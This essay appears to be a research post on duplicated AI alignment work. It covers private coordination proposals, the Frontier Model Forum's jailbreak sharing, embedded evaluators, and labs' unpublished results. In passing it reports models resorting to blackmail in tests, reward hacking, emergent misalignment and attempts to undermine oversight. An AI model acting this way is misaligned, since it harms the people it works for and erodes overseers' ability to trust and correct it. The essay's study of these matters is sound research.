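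porby then asked about a dozen people in the field. They generally thought that the hub might be useful if it took off, but it didn't solve a problem that any of them actually had. None was eager to do the coordinating. porby also came to expect that people in large organisations would submit nothing that they wouldn't publish openly, which removes the third of the three cases. Running the hub would mean paying some of the field's most trusted and knowledgeable people to stop doing research. porby concluded that there was still an important gap in coordination but that this design didn't fill it well.

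The lack of volunteers is weaker evidence than it looks. If one in ten such people would have taken the job, a dozen conversations would turn up none with probability $0.9^{12}$, or about 28%, and the hub needed only a few readers. The low demand was a bigger problem. A reader can notice an overlap from submissions alone only if both groups submit. If a fraction $p$ of groups use the hub, and groups decide independently, it can catch only about $p^2$ of the overlaps, which is 1% if a tenth of groups take part and 25% if half do. Early users would get almost nothing back, so few would stay long enough for the hub to become useful.

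A public claim list has less of this problem because a single claim can warn every reader. The hub lacked that advantage because it was designed for secrecy.

### Leventov's shared space

In January 2023 Roman Leventov, another alignment researcher, made a simpler proposal, that one safety lab, or preferably several together, open their internal documents and chat to outside researchers. The outsiders would sign a confidentiality agreement and accept limits on publishing and on working for competitors. They would have no salary or manager, and everyone inside could see more or less everything. Leventov hoped this would prevent two groups from unknowingly starting the same project, and would suit researchers abroad who couldn't quickly get a US visa to join a lab.

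Leventov thought porby had asked people the wrong question, because duplication is a problem for the field and individual researchers may not feel it even when it is serious. This is a fair point, since someone who repeats an unpublished result may never find out. But porby replied that a system still needs people who find it valuable enough to use. Leventov couldn't imagine it going unused, because three people had been frustrated enough to write public posts about the problem and a fourth had complained privately.

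porby considered Leventov's version much more practical, mainly because it didn't rely on a few coordinators to connect everyone else's work, but had a series of questions about how to run it:

- Who gets in, and who checks them? A grant or some good forum posts might be enough, or the space might need its own vetting.
- What exactly do members sign, and which information counts as private?
- Would the host lab's own staff have to stay out to avoid legal taint?
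- Could people at companies that can't join still pass information in, or receive an edited version?
- How dangerous can the information be before it doesn't belong there?

The last question limits the design most. By Conjecture's arithmetic, 50 members who are each 99% reliable have only a 61% chance of keeping everything secret. porby guessed that the limit on what could be shared would have to be fairly low, but would still allow most of the capability ideas people come across in alignment work. Leventov thought there might be too few members, because academics need to publish, which would leave mostly independent researchers.

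Nobody seems to have built either system. Others have had similar ideas. *a quick list of some problems in ai alignment as a field* argues for one large organisation, open internally but closed to outsiders, with several teams trying different approaches, and judges that MIRI fell short of this. *giving the alignment research community an edge* suggests a private forum but raises the concern that hackers, or moles in the community, could gain access to it.

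### What AI companies share with each other

The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit supported by AI companies. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a US congressional subcommittee in June that its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, all the firms that were then members signed an agreement to share some safety information privately. The agreement covers ways to get around a model's safeguards, attempts to steal or tamper with models, and dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

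The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop datasets for testing how models respond to dual-use requests. The Forum planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other developers of frontier models.

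The Forum has much of what porby's hub lacked, including paid staff and lawyers who worked out how competitors could share information without breaking antitrust law. Its members also had a clear reason to take part, since a jailbreak that works on one company's model may well work on another's. Sharing jailbreaks must save them some duplicated work, but avoiding duplicated research isn't among the agreement's stated aims. Most alignment research, such as a new way to train an honest model, also falls outside the agreement's three categories of vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities.

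Independent researchers and universities get almost nothing directly from the Forum, which hopes to publish more about its resources but intends to share some only with trusted recipients because they are too sensitive to release. The comment *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* suggests that the Forum could become a private channel for safety research between labs, because a company's lawyers may approve sharing a result with other labs even if they would object to publishing it. The commenter could say little about how the agreement works because its full text isn't public. Such a channel would help porby's company employee but not the two independent researchers.

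### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff roughly the same access to its offices and internal tools as its own risk assessors have. It encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR can publish its conclusions. Anthropic can't veto a report, but it can remove certain categories of information, such as customer data and model architectures, and METR can then say publicly whether it thought the removal was justified. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable and to narrow the gap between what evaluators understand and what it knows. It doesn't give avoiding repeated research as a reason.

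METR's first major report under this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and that most of the speed-up came from using AI in its research. The report also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table describing the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

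A UK parliamentary committee asked for the full version. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused on 4 December and accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy. Researchers who want to measure the same thing elsewhere can use METR's conclusions, but they will have to gather much of the evidence again.

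OpenAI followed in November with four outside assessors, each with a narrower task, as it announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Access or staffing |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine oversight, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, training attempts and monitoring records |
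| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks with a handful of models, including their raw reasoning |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | Interpretability researchers using Goodfire's own software |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of them.

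The limits on publishing matter more for duplication. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce, a nonprofit, will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but can't publish results about it. Outsiders have the least chance of finding those results any other way. OpenAI can also ask Transluce to redact non-public information. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce will report publicly which access requests OpenAI turned down.

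Apollo Research has a similar right to explain its limits, and calls that right essential in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). But it can publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that OpenAI tried a monitoring method that failed, and OpenAI won't confirm this, Apollo may have to repeat the test before publishing the result.

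These assessments also repeat company work on purpose. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. An assessor who reran one of OpenAI's tests and got the same answer would therefore serve the assessment's purpose by replicating the result.

METR now has staff or projects inside two competing companies, so its position is close to that of porby's trusted readers. It could notice that both companies were developing the same monitor, or that one had already abandoned what the other was about to try. Its confidentiality obligations presumably prevent it from telling either company. It can use what it has seen to choose its own next project, but other research groups don't have that information.

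Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of verification is premature because the field has no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might undermine human control. Developing one will take many groups that can see and criticise the same evidence, and a few assessors under confidentiality agreements can't replace them. The assessors could still save other groups some work if companies let them publish a list of the internal tests they reviewed, with a line on what each measures and whether it worked.

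## Unpublished results at AI companies and their rediscovery outside

Most alignment researchers have no agreement with a lab and no close friend inside one, so they choose projects based on what is public and end up repeating private work. A team at a frontier lab gets a result, then uses it or drops the idea without writing anything up. Some months later, an outside group finds nothing in the literature, reasonably concludes that the question is open, and spends a few months getting the same answer. Unless someone at the lab speaks up, nobody outside learns that the work was a repeat.

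Some outside researchers are wary of rediscovering a company's unpublished results. When they think of an obvious experiment, they assume that a company with far more computing power must have run it, and they work on something else. If the company never ran it and other groups reason the same way, nobody runs the experiment.

### When to give up a project

Some invented numbers show how the two errors trade off. Suppose a project is worth 100 if it is new and 30 if a lab has already done it privately, while the group's next-best project is worth 80 either way. If $q$ is the probability that a lab has done the first project, its expected value is

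$$100(1-q) + 30q = 100 - 70q,$$

which falls below 80 once $q$ exceeds $2/7$, or about 29%. The group should therefore switch even when it thinks the lab probably hasn't done the work. At $q = 0.4$ switching is the right decision, but there is still a 60% chance that the better project was open and now goes undone.

For one group, the loss from that mistake is only 20. The field loses more because outside groups read the same papers and hear the same rumours, so they tend to reach similar values of $q$. If ten groups could do the project and all put $q$ at 0.4, none of them does it.

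If the lab simply told the group whether it had done the work, the group could take the first project when it was open and the other one when it wasn't. Compared with the group's best guess, that answer is worth

$$\min\big(50q,\; 20(1-q)\big).$$

This peaks at about 14 when $q$ is 29% and falls to about 2 when $q$ is 5% or 90%. A lab that wants to help outsiders should therefore start with the topics where they are least sure what it has done.

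### What staff say stays internal

The best collection of evidence is a 2025 post, *On closed-door AI safety research*. Its author, then a MATS participant, looked up the labs' publication policies and asked current and former employees about them. The author is confident that labs keep some safety research internal but much less sure why.

Accounts from OpenAI seem to conflict. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked there from May 2024 to June 2025 according to Gizmodo, wrote after leaving that most of the company's safety work isn't published and that OpenAI should do more to get it out. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said most of its research on existential risk is published. Steven Adler, a former employee, reported pushback on several projects that drew attention to such risks. Gao had never experienced such pushback but warned that others at the company might.

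French-Owen and Gao could both be right, because they were talking about different work. French-Owen saw many people working mostly on practical problems, such as hate speech, self-harm and prompt injection (hidden instructions in text that a model reads). Gao meant research on existential risk. If both are right, an outsider should assume a higher $q$ for a new defence against prompt injection than for a study of power-seeking. Gao and Adler do disagree, but they may have worked on different projects, and an author who gets pushback may still be allowed to publish.

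Other sources spoke anonymously. A former policy researcher at OpenAI said that approval to publish had become harder to get over the years, especially for work that described a problem without a solution. Another former employee said the company's Superalignment team, which OpenAI later disbanded, was mostly free to publish. Two Anthropic researchers, one asked in late 2023 and the other in 2025, said that staff can generally publish safety research but that not all of it is published. The first added that this was the policy even when publishing hurt the company commercially.

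That makes seven people at two companies, and "most" is the closest any of them came to a number.

The main evidence about Google DeepMind is an April 2025 Financial Times report, which drew on seven current and former research scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" generative AI papers face a six-month embargo, and researchers often have to convince several colleagues that a paper is worth publishing. Nolan (2026) recalls in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research.

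It isn't clear whether alignment papers count as strategic. A paper on interpreting a small open model probably wouldn't, but one on a training method that made Gemini both safer and more useful might. If a paper does count, the embargo gives other groups much longer to start the same work without knowing about it. If a project takes three months and DeepMind then holds the paper for six, that period grows from three months to nine. If outside groups start such projects at a steady rate, three times as many will overlap with DeepMind's.

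### What publication counts can't show

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) counted 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 generative AI papers that five companies and six US universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies published 383 of the safety papers and the universities 795. The paper also lists 2,157 generative AI papers for the companies and 6,104 for the universities, but these figures add up to 9,439 only if the safety papers are counted separately. In that case, safety makes up 15% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. If the larger figures already include the safety papers, the shares are 18% and 13%.

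These companies publish proportionately more on safety than the universities do. The number of papers doesn't show how much they leave unpublished, because nobody outside the companies knows how many projects they ran. A company with 60 papers could have finished 70 projects or 600. Strauss and colleagues write that companies increasingly keep findings internal, but a fall in the number of papers could equally mean that a company did less research.

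They also found that only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation or medical and financial uses. This may not be a gap for outsiders to fill, because the companies hold the records of how people use their models and may have studied these questions privately. The mapping by Delaney and colleagues also left out unpublished research.

### Signs from 2026

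Reports from 2026 suggest that AI companies now keep more of their research internal, though most concern AI research in general rather than alignment. Semafor's January article *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* describes companies withholding research they might once have shared, which slows the exchange of ideas.

Labs also have models that they use only internally, including at least one that Transluce will assess at OpenAI. Outsiders can't use these models, so they can't duplicate experiments on them. But they may spend months finding out whether a monitoring method works on public models when a lab already knows that it fails on internal ones.

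The volume of research is also growing quickly. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's AI agents now do over three days' worth of research for each day its human staff work. If a lab's output quadruples while it publishes the same number of papers, the published share falls by three-quarters. Agents can draft papers, but people still have to check them and approve their release.

Staff take some of this knowledge with them when they change jobs. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, according to figures Nolan obtained from the data company Zeki. Zeki's founder noted that DeepMind had begun to fall behind in hiring as it tightened its publication rules, though staff also blamed morale and rivals' pay. Because so many people move between labs, private results probably reach rival companies before they reach universities,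 so academics and independent researchers repeat more of the work.

### Why labs don't publish

The table separates what people with direct knowledge have described from what others have guessed. None of it comes from a lab's official explanation.

| Reason | What insiders have described | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Anthropic teams weigh a result's usefulness against the effort of writing it up | This accounts for most unpublished safety work |
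| Publication standards | DeepMind researchers often have to convince several colleagues | Labs leave out engineering improvements because they don't seem novel enough |
| Dual-use risk | Anthropic appears to weigh it case by case | Labs sometimes keep such results for their own benefit |
| Reputation | DeepMind held back unflattering results, and Adler met pushback at OpenAI | A lab might hide a safety method that it found too expensive to use |
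| Commercial advantage | DeepMind delays "strategic" papers | Labs hoard alignment methods so as to be the only safe supplier, or to be ready first for new laws |

Lack of time is probably the most important reason safety results go unpublished. *On closed-door AI safety research* attributes most of today's unpublished safety work to ordinary causes like this, though most of the post is about less innocent ones. Gao made a similar guess about everyday safety work at OpenAI, that the company values putting things into products much more than writing papers.

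Dual-use risk may cover more than jailbreaks and bioweapons. Scalable oversight research looks for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check. One reader of the post pointed out that this work is a large part of the labs' safety research and also makes models more capable. Labs would have reason not to publish it by default.

There is fairly direct evidence that companies withhold results out of concern for reputation. Former DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times that the company held back work showing Google's models performing worse than others, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. It also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, so it wasn't only avoiding embarrassment to itself. Outside alignment, WIRED's sources described OpenAI as more reluctant to publish research on AI's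 economic harms, according to Windows Central. Openness can also hurt a company's reputation. When Anthropic reported that Claude would resort to blackmail in a test, another reader of the post saw many news articles vilifying Claude, although models from other companies did the same thing.

The commercial case is more speculative and depends on whether customers pay for safety. The post's author points to self-driving car makers. Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people in that industry in 2025 and found that the interviewees treated safety knowledge as a competitive edge. One complained that cars in the Bay Area "just collect the same data over and over".

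A commenter doubted that the comparison holds for the largest risks. A business gains directly from a model that doesn't cheat on its tasks, but it bears only a tiny share of the harm from a global catastrophe, so it won't pay much extra to a supplier that reduces that risk. The author replied that the two problems are hard to separate, because a model that secretly takes computing power for its own purposes is both a nuisance to the customer and a sign of something worse.

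The commenter seems right about research that bears only on catastrophe. Methods against reward hacking are different because they improve a product immediately, which gives a lab a reason to keep them secret. Outsiders also like to work on reward hacking, since it's easy to measure in small models. If commercial secrecy causes much duplication in alignment, reward hacking research is a likely place to find it.

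### Looking for a confirmed case

No lab seems to have publicly identified an outsider's alignment result as one it already had, so it is unclear how often outsiders have rediscovered labs' private results.

Someone at an AI company could easily have seen emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow from training a model on insecure code, before it was published, because labs often fine-tune models on flawed data. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) called the finding surprising in *Emergent Misalignment*. No company appears to have reported an earlier version, and researchers at OpenAI later published their own study of why it happens. This fits with the result being new to them, but doesn't prove it. An engineer may well have seen a fine-tuned model misbehave, blamed the data and started again, without realising there was anything to discover.

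A stronger case concerns training models on text about well-behaved AI. Language models learn what AI systems are supposed to be like from stories and articles, many of which describe machines that deceive people or seize power. By mid-2025, alignment researchers were openly discussing whether this makes models misbehave, which Alex Turner called self-fulfilling misalignment.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues published what they called the first controlled study of the idea. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They then gave all the models the same further training and asked them to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of invented situations. The model trained on ordinary data chose the bad action 46% of the time. The rate was 35% for a model trained with extra documents about well-behaved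 AI and with most other text about AI removed.

Anthropic was already using a similar method when Tice's paper appeared. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) describes training Claude on stories about AI systems that behave admirably and on documents about its constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave. The company had applied these new methods to every production model starting with Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025, more than five months before Anthropic published a description of them.

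This is the closest case to a confirmed rediscovery, but it only partly qualifies. Both groups started from an idea that was already public, and they probably worked on it at the same time. Anthropic's project began after problems with Claude 4 in spring 2025, and Tice's team must also have started well before January, since training models from scratch takes time. Their results also differ, because Tice's team tested text inserted during original training, while Anthropic added its documents afterwards.

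### What the delay cost

In March 2026, between the two publications, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of Tice's released documents on a model the size of o4-mini.

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | January 2026 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
| Text added | Scenarios in which an AI chooses well | The same documents | Documents about the constitution, and stories |
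| Later training | The same general and alignment training for all models | Maths, coding and reasoning, with no safety training | Harmlessness training, in the test of whether the effect lasts |
| Main finding | Fewer bad choices | A difference on similar questions that faded on realistic tests | Blackmail in one test fell from 65% to 19% |

The OpenAI researchers compared models trained on text about good AI, on text about misbehaving AI, and on neither. On tests of models acting as agents, the three did not differ significantly on average. On one benchmark, the model trained on text about misbehaving AI behaved better than the one trained on text about good AI. The researchers suggested trying other kinds of text, including documents that teach a model its own specification.

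Anthropic had already been doing roughly that for months. Unless someone at OpenAI had heard about it informally, OpenAI was unknowingly proposing as future research something Anthropic already used in every new model. An earlier note from Anthropic would probably have led the OpenAI team to test both kinds of document at once. Nobody can say whether the two labs disagree because of the documents or the training that followed. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit survived reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, while OpenAI's model went through reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning.

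Anthropic also had a failure that would have been useful to outsiders. It tried the natural first way to stop a model from blackmailing people in a test, which is to train it on similar situations in which it behaves well. Training on about 10,000 of these examples only reduced the average rate of misbehaviour on three such tests from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the model also explained its values brought the rate down to about 3%. A set of conversations in which the user, rather than the model, faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice worked as well as a set of test-like examples 28 times its size, and did better on a broader check of the model's behaviour.

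Anyone outside Anthropic who worked on this problem before May 2026 could have spent weeks on the approach that hardly worked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 might even have encouraged them, because Anthropic had trained it on situations like those in the test, and it almost never blackmailed anyone when tested. Anthropic knew that this model still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Opus 4.5 did.

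### Why so few cases come to light

A rediscovery becomes visible only if the lab later publishes work similar enough for readers to notice the overlap, with enough dates to show that the lab was first. The Anthropic case came to light only because the paper happened to name the models the method had been used on. Most labs have little to gain from volunteering this information. A company that tells outsiders it already had their result invites questions about why it didn't publish, and without evidence it looks resentful that others published first.

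The shortage of confirmed cases is weak evidence that outside researchers rarely repeat labs' unpublished results. Suppose a fifth of outside results are repeats, and labs disclose one in twenty of those. Then only 1% of outside results would be confirmed repeats, and someone who checked 20 outside results would find none with probability $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%.

### A lab repeats an academic result

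AI companies also rediscover results from outside, and outsiders can see when this happens. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compared the released Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had been through only initial training and supervised fine-tuning (SFT). To the team's surprise, the results were very similar on tests of misaligned decisions, refusals and reward hacking, so later stages such as reinforcement learning seemed to add little.

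Siva Reddy, of McGill University and the Mila institute in Montreal, complained on X that DeepMind had rediscovered "our year old work". Reddy's post didn't name the paper, but the obvious match is *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), which Reddy co-wrote. It appeared in October, so it was closer to eight months old. DeepMind's post doesn't cite it.

Bhatia and colleagues followed four open models through training and asked them 550 questions on 11 subjects, such as immigration and abortion. At each point they measured how often a model supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the issue. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changed these stances quickly. In one case, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 within the first 9% of training steps. Preference optimisation, a later stage in which a model learns which of two responses people prefer, usually changed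 them much less. Bhatia and colleagues call its effect minimal, which is a little strong, since one method raised support on climate change by 0.27.

The general conclusion was the same in both cases, so Reddy had a point. But DeepMind's work wasn't strictly duplicated effort, because opinions on immigration are very different from cheating on a programming task, and no outsider could have run the experiment on Gemini.

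The missed paper mattered more for interpreting the result. A commenter suggested that Google might be bad at using reinforcement learning for safety. Bhatia and colleagues had found another possible reason why later training does so little. In standard datasets, the preferred and rejected responses express nearly the same values, so the model learns almost nothing from comparing them. When they built a dataset with a clear contrast, preference optimisation did change the models' values. Only DeepMind's staff could check whether the same applies to Gemini's training data.

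Publishing isn't enough to prevent duplicated work. Reddy's paper was public, along with its code and data, but a well-staffed team working on the same question seems to have missed it.

### What an outside repeat is worth

*On closed-door AI safety research* gives a good argument in a footnote that outsiders shouldn't worry much about repeating private work. An outside result is public, so every lab can use it, and a second group with a different setup may catch a mistake or find out how far the result extends.

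This suggests that 30 is often too low a value for a repeat. Suppose the project's value of 100 comes from benefiting three labs equally, and one of them already has the result. A public repeat still helps the other two, so it is worth about 67. The outsider should then switch only if $q$ exceeds $20/33$, or about 60%. A value of 30 suits a result that only one company can use, or one that the company is about to publish.

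For example, OpenAI could test the documents from Tice's paper within about two months because they were public, and it found limits that the original study hadn't tested for. Whatever Anthropic already knew, nobody outside the company could test its version this way. Kutasov and colleagues now say that replication at other labs is essential to justified confidence in alignment methods.

Outside rediscovery is least likely to make up for a lab's unpublished results when those results are failures. Outsiders who repeat a lab's failed experiment often don't publish it either, so the work is done twice, the rest of the field learns nothing from it, and a third group can run the same experiment again.

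### What labs could publish instead

Brief notes are the most promising remedy when lack of time keeps results unpublished. If a note takes two days to write, and one in ten saves an outside group 60 working days, then ten notes take 20 days and save 60. Anthropic's Circuits Updates are notes of this kind, OpenAI released its March findings as early negative results, and DeepMind's post on SFT is only a few paragraphs long.

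A note can be too brief, though. Readers of that post had to ask what counted as SFT, whether the team had used the same data as the released models, and how much the initial training had contributed. Someone deciding whether to repeat an experiment needs to know the model, the data and what the team tried. Asking readers for earlier work would also help, since Reddy could have supplied a reference on the first day.

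A lab that can't release its results could still publish a list of the topics it has worked on, without the findings. This would help most with topics near the 29% threshold, but a careless list could do harm. If "we have worked on this" means the lab has the answer only half the time, readers will put $q$ at 50% and drop the topic, though half of those questions will still be unanswered. For each topic, the lab should state whether it answered the question, gave up or is still working on it. Some titles would give away too much, and the lab would have to leave those off.

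A lab might more easily approve publishing a list of things it is not doing, because the list would reveal no results. It would also correct the assumption that someone at the lab must already have run the obvious experiment. The list would need a date, because labs change their plans.

Delayed release works for commercial concerns and some dual-use concerns, which may fade as competitors catch up. A six-month embargo is much better for outsiders than permanent silence, and a lab could reduce duplicated work further by announcing the paper's title when the delay begins. Delay doesn't help when nobody has time to write up a result, because after six months the team has moved on and remembers less of what it did.

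Companies could also make their later claims of priority checkable by writing a dated memo about a result and publishing a digital fingerprint of the file. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the result, but the company could later use it to prove that it had the result by that date. This wouldn't prevent other groups from repeating the work, but it would help people count how often that happens.

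Stronger measures raise the question of what counts as safety research. *On closed-door AI safety research* considers laws requiring labs to publish it, tax breaks for those that do, and third-party audits under confidentiality agreements. Its author worries that a legal duty could lead labs to relabel safety work as capabilities work, or to do less of it. Auditors could catch some relabelling, but they would have to judge cases like reinforcement learning from human feedback, which researchers developed to align models and which also made chatbots profitable. A private exchange through the Frontier Model Forum wouldn't need a public definition, but it wouldn't help outsiders.
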